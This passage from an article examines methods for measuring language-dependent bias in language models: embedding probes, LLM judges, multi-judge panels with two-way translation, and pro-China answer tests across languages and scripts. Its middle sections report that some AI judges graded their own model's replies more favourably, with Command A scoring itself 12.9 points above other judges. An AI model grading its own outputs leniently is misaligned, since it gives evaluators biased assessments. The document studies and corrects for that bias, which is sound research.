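The three embedding models came from Cohere, Alibaba and Google, all of which also had language models in the test. Their results agreed closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.89 across topics and languages. The pattern also barely changed when the researchers kept only the 1,390 cells in which the probe separated the two sides well. So the result didn't come from a single embedding model or from poor separation in a few languages. But the three models could share a weakness that their agreement wouldn't reveal, just as judges from several families can share a language bias. A simple test for a family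 effect would be to check whether Cohere's embedding model places text generated by Cohere differently than the other two embedding models do.

The probe also discards something that a judge would keep, because each cell has its own scale. Suppose readers rate texts from 0 (hostile) to 10 (favourable):

| Language | Case against | Neutral text | Case for | Position between the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
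| English | 2 | 5 | 8 | halfway |
| Hindi | 4 | 7 | 10 | halfway |

Readers would find the neutral Hindi text two points more favourable, but the probe would detect no difference. For the same reason, the probe can miss a difference between two models if one is more favourable in everything it writes. The finding about language and model therefore concerns where models place the middle, not how favourable their texts are.

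#### The judge in the same study

For a second analysis, Amayuelas and colleagues went back to using a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which graded 12,318 pairs of argumentative passages with a rubric based on Anthropic's. It graded the model's treatment of the two sides as unequal in 14.5% of the pairs. These failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and nearly always favoured the side supporting the position.

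Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the 11 models, and it gave its own pairs the highest score, 99.6%. The researchers had anticipated this problem, so they tried three judges and compared each judge's grades for its own replies with the average of the other two judges' grades. Cohere's Command A graded itself 12.9 points higher than that average, GPT-5.4 mini 0.23 points higher, and Gemini 0.45 points lower. The researchers chose Gemini partly for this reason.

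That comparison leaves out how strict each judge is in general. Across all the replies, Gemini passed 85.9% of pairs, GPT-5.4 mini passed 97.2%, and Command A passed somewhere from 85.9% to 97.2%. Gemini was at least 5.6 points stricter than the average of the other two, but hardly stricter on its own replies. Self-preference could have cancelled its usual strictness, or its replies may have left little to criticise, since it also passed 98.8% of the pairs by Mistral Large, an unrelated model. The lack of faults would be the more likely explanation if the other judges' grades were as close to Gemini's for Mistral Large as they were for Gemini's own replies.

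The choice of judge also matters because judges can read the same rubric differently, whoever wrote the replies. GPT-5.4 mini passed replies that listed the arguments someone had asked for and then rebutted each one, which is close to what GPT-5 did in Anthropic's check. The researchers read 12 of the 258 pairs that Gemini failed on these grounds and GPT-5.4 mini passed, and sided with Gemini on 11. The two OpenAI judges thus seem to share a lenient reading of the rubric, but other companies' models can share it too. Command A agreed with GPT-5.4 mini (kappa 0.61) much more than with Gemini (0.20). Anyone who adds a second judge to test for family preference therefore has to work out whether a disagreement comes from that preference or from a different reading of the rubric.

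Models whose neutral point depended less on language also tended to score as more even-handed, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 11 models. The probe results therefore appear consistent with the judge's scores, but Gemini is at the extreme of both measures and graded its own even-handedness. Without Gemini, the correlation is −0.53, and its 95% interval includes zero.

### Answers about China in two languages

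Vals AI, a company that tests language models, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models to measure how pro-China their answers were (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). It asked them in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, using both the Simplified script (used in mainland China) and the Traditional script (used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, supports government authority or describes the government positively from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Scores run from −1 to +1.

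Most models gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. This was true of both Chinese and American models, but the differences were much larger in the Chinese ones. Answers in Simplified Chinese were also slightly more pro-China than answers in Traditional Chinese.

A scorer that read all Chinese text as more favourable would produce the first of these results but not the second, because it would raise every model's Chinese scores by about the same amount. Similarly, a scorer that is bad at Chinese would presumably have about as much trouble with one script as with the other, so misreading is a less plausible explanation for a gap between them. Neither argument is proof, but any study that covers several authors and closely related forms of a language can use both.

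Ozerov suggests that models may treat the language of a question as a clue to who is asking. In a test that supports this, some models gave more pro-China answers when the system prompt described them as working for a company in mainland China rather than one in the United States. The language of the question can stay the same in the test, so it gives evidence of a real change in the answers without comparing labels across languages.

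#### A panel that reads both answers in one language

*Model Audit*, from a separate project, moved away from same-family judges. In the project's original paper, GPT-4o judged GPT models and Claude Opus judged Claude models. *Model Audit* put 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions to nine models in English and Chinese, and six judges from five developers decided which of a model's two answers was more favourable. Every model's answers were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when the questions were asked in Chinese.

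The same model writes both answers in a pair, so a judge's preference for its own model family could distort the comparison only if that preference depends on language. Averaging over a panel of judges reduces this distortion. If a Claude judge exaggerates the gap in Claude's answers by 12 points and the other five judges do not, the panel's average moves by only 2 points.

The audit also used Google Translate to put the Chinese answers into English and the English ones into Chinese, so judges always compared two texts in the same language and any preference for Chinese text canceled out too. Machine translation adds its own bias, but translating in both directions can offset it. Suppose the Chinese answer should win 60% of the time, and judges choose a translated text 5 percentage points too often. The Chinese answer wins 65% of comparisons in English, where it is the translated one, and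 55% in Chinese, where it is the original. The average is the correct 60%. None of these steps would remove an error that the whole panel makes in both languages.

Comparing a model only with itself can hide a lean that is the same in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won just 59% of comparisons with its English answers, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. In *Cross-Model Audit*, where judges also compared different models' answers, it was the most pro-China model in both languages. The neutral point has the same limitation, which may partly explain why the choice of model seemed to matter so little in *Clash of Languages*. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* used 36,000 parallel prompts and found that the prompt language and the model's country of origin both affected political bias. The topic also mattered, with language dominating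 on issues related to China.

A judge's model family matters more when the aim is to compare models. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), GPT-4o helped score 7,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, so the judge was related only to o3-mini-high. Human annotation served as a check. In a smaller test on the forum LessWrong, *attempting to quantify chinese bias in open source llms*, gpt-oss-120b rated its relative gpt-oss-20b the least biased model. The author attributes this to the relationship, but an unrelated model, ministral-14b, came a close second, so gpt-oss-20b may have deserved its score.

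### Using these methods on warmth

Anthropic's finding about Hindi could be wrong in several ways, and each method would deal with some of them. The table assumes that Claude writes the warm and rigorous passages for the probe.

| Possible error | Second judge from another family | Panel comparing both versions in one language | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Claude judge adds warmth to every Hindi reply | Reveals it, unless the second judge does the same | Cancels it | Cancels it |
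| Only Claude mistakes a Hindi courtesy for warmth | Reveals it | Shrinks it | Keeps it |
| Judges from every family make that mistake | Misses it | Keeps it when the judges read Hindi | Keeps it if Claude writes the courtesy mainly in warm passages |

The probe does worst in the second row. Claude would put the courteous phrase it misreads into its warm passages, so the probe would learn that the phrase marks warmth and score ordinary courteous replies as warm. Claude's misunderstanding of Hindi would still determine the result, even though no judge had read anything.

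Hindi speakers could instead write the warm and rigorous passages in Hindi, and English speakers could write the English ones. The probe would then measure Claude's replies against people's idea of warmth in each language. Ten passages of each kind were enough to train a probe for one cell in *Clash of Languages*, so this would take much less human work than labelling thousands of replies. The method would still depend on how well the embedding model represents Hindi. The researchers could test that by holding back some of the human passages and checking whether the probe sorts them correctly.
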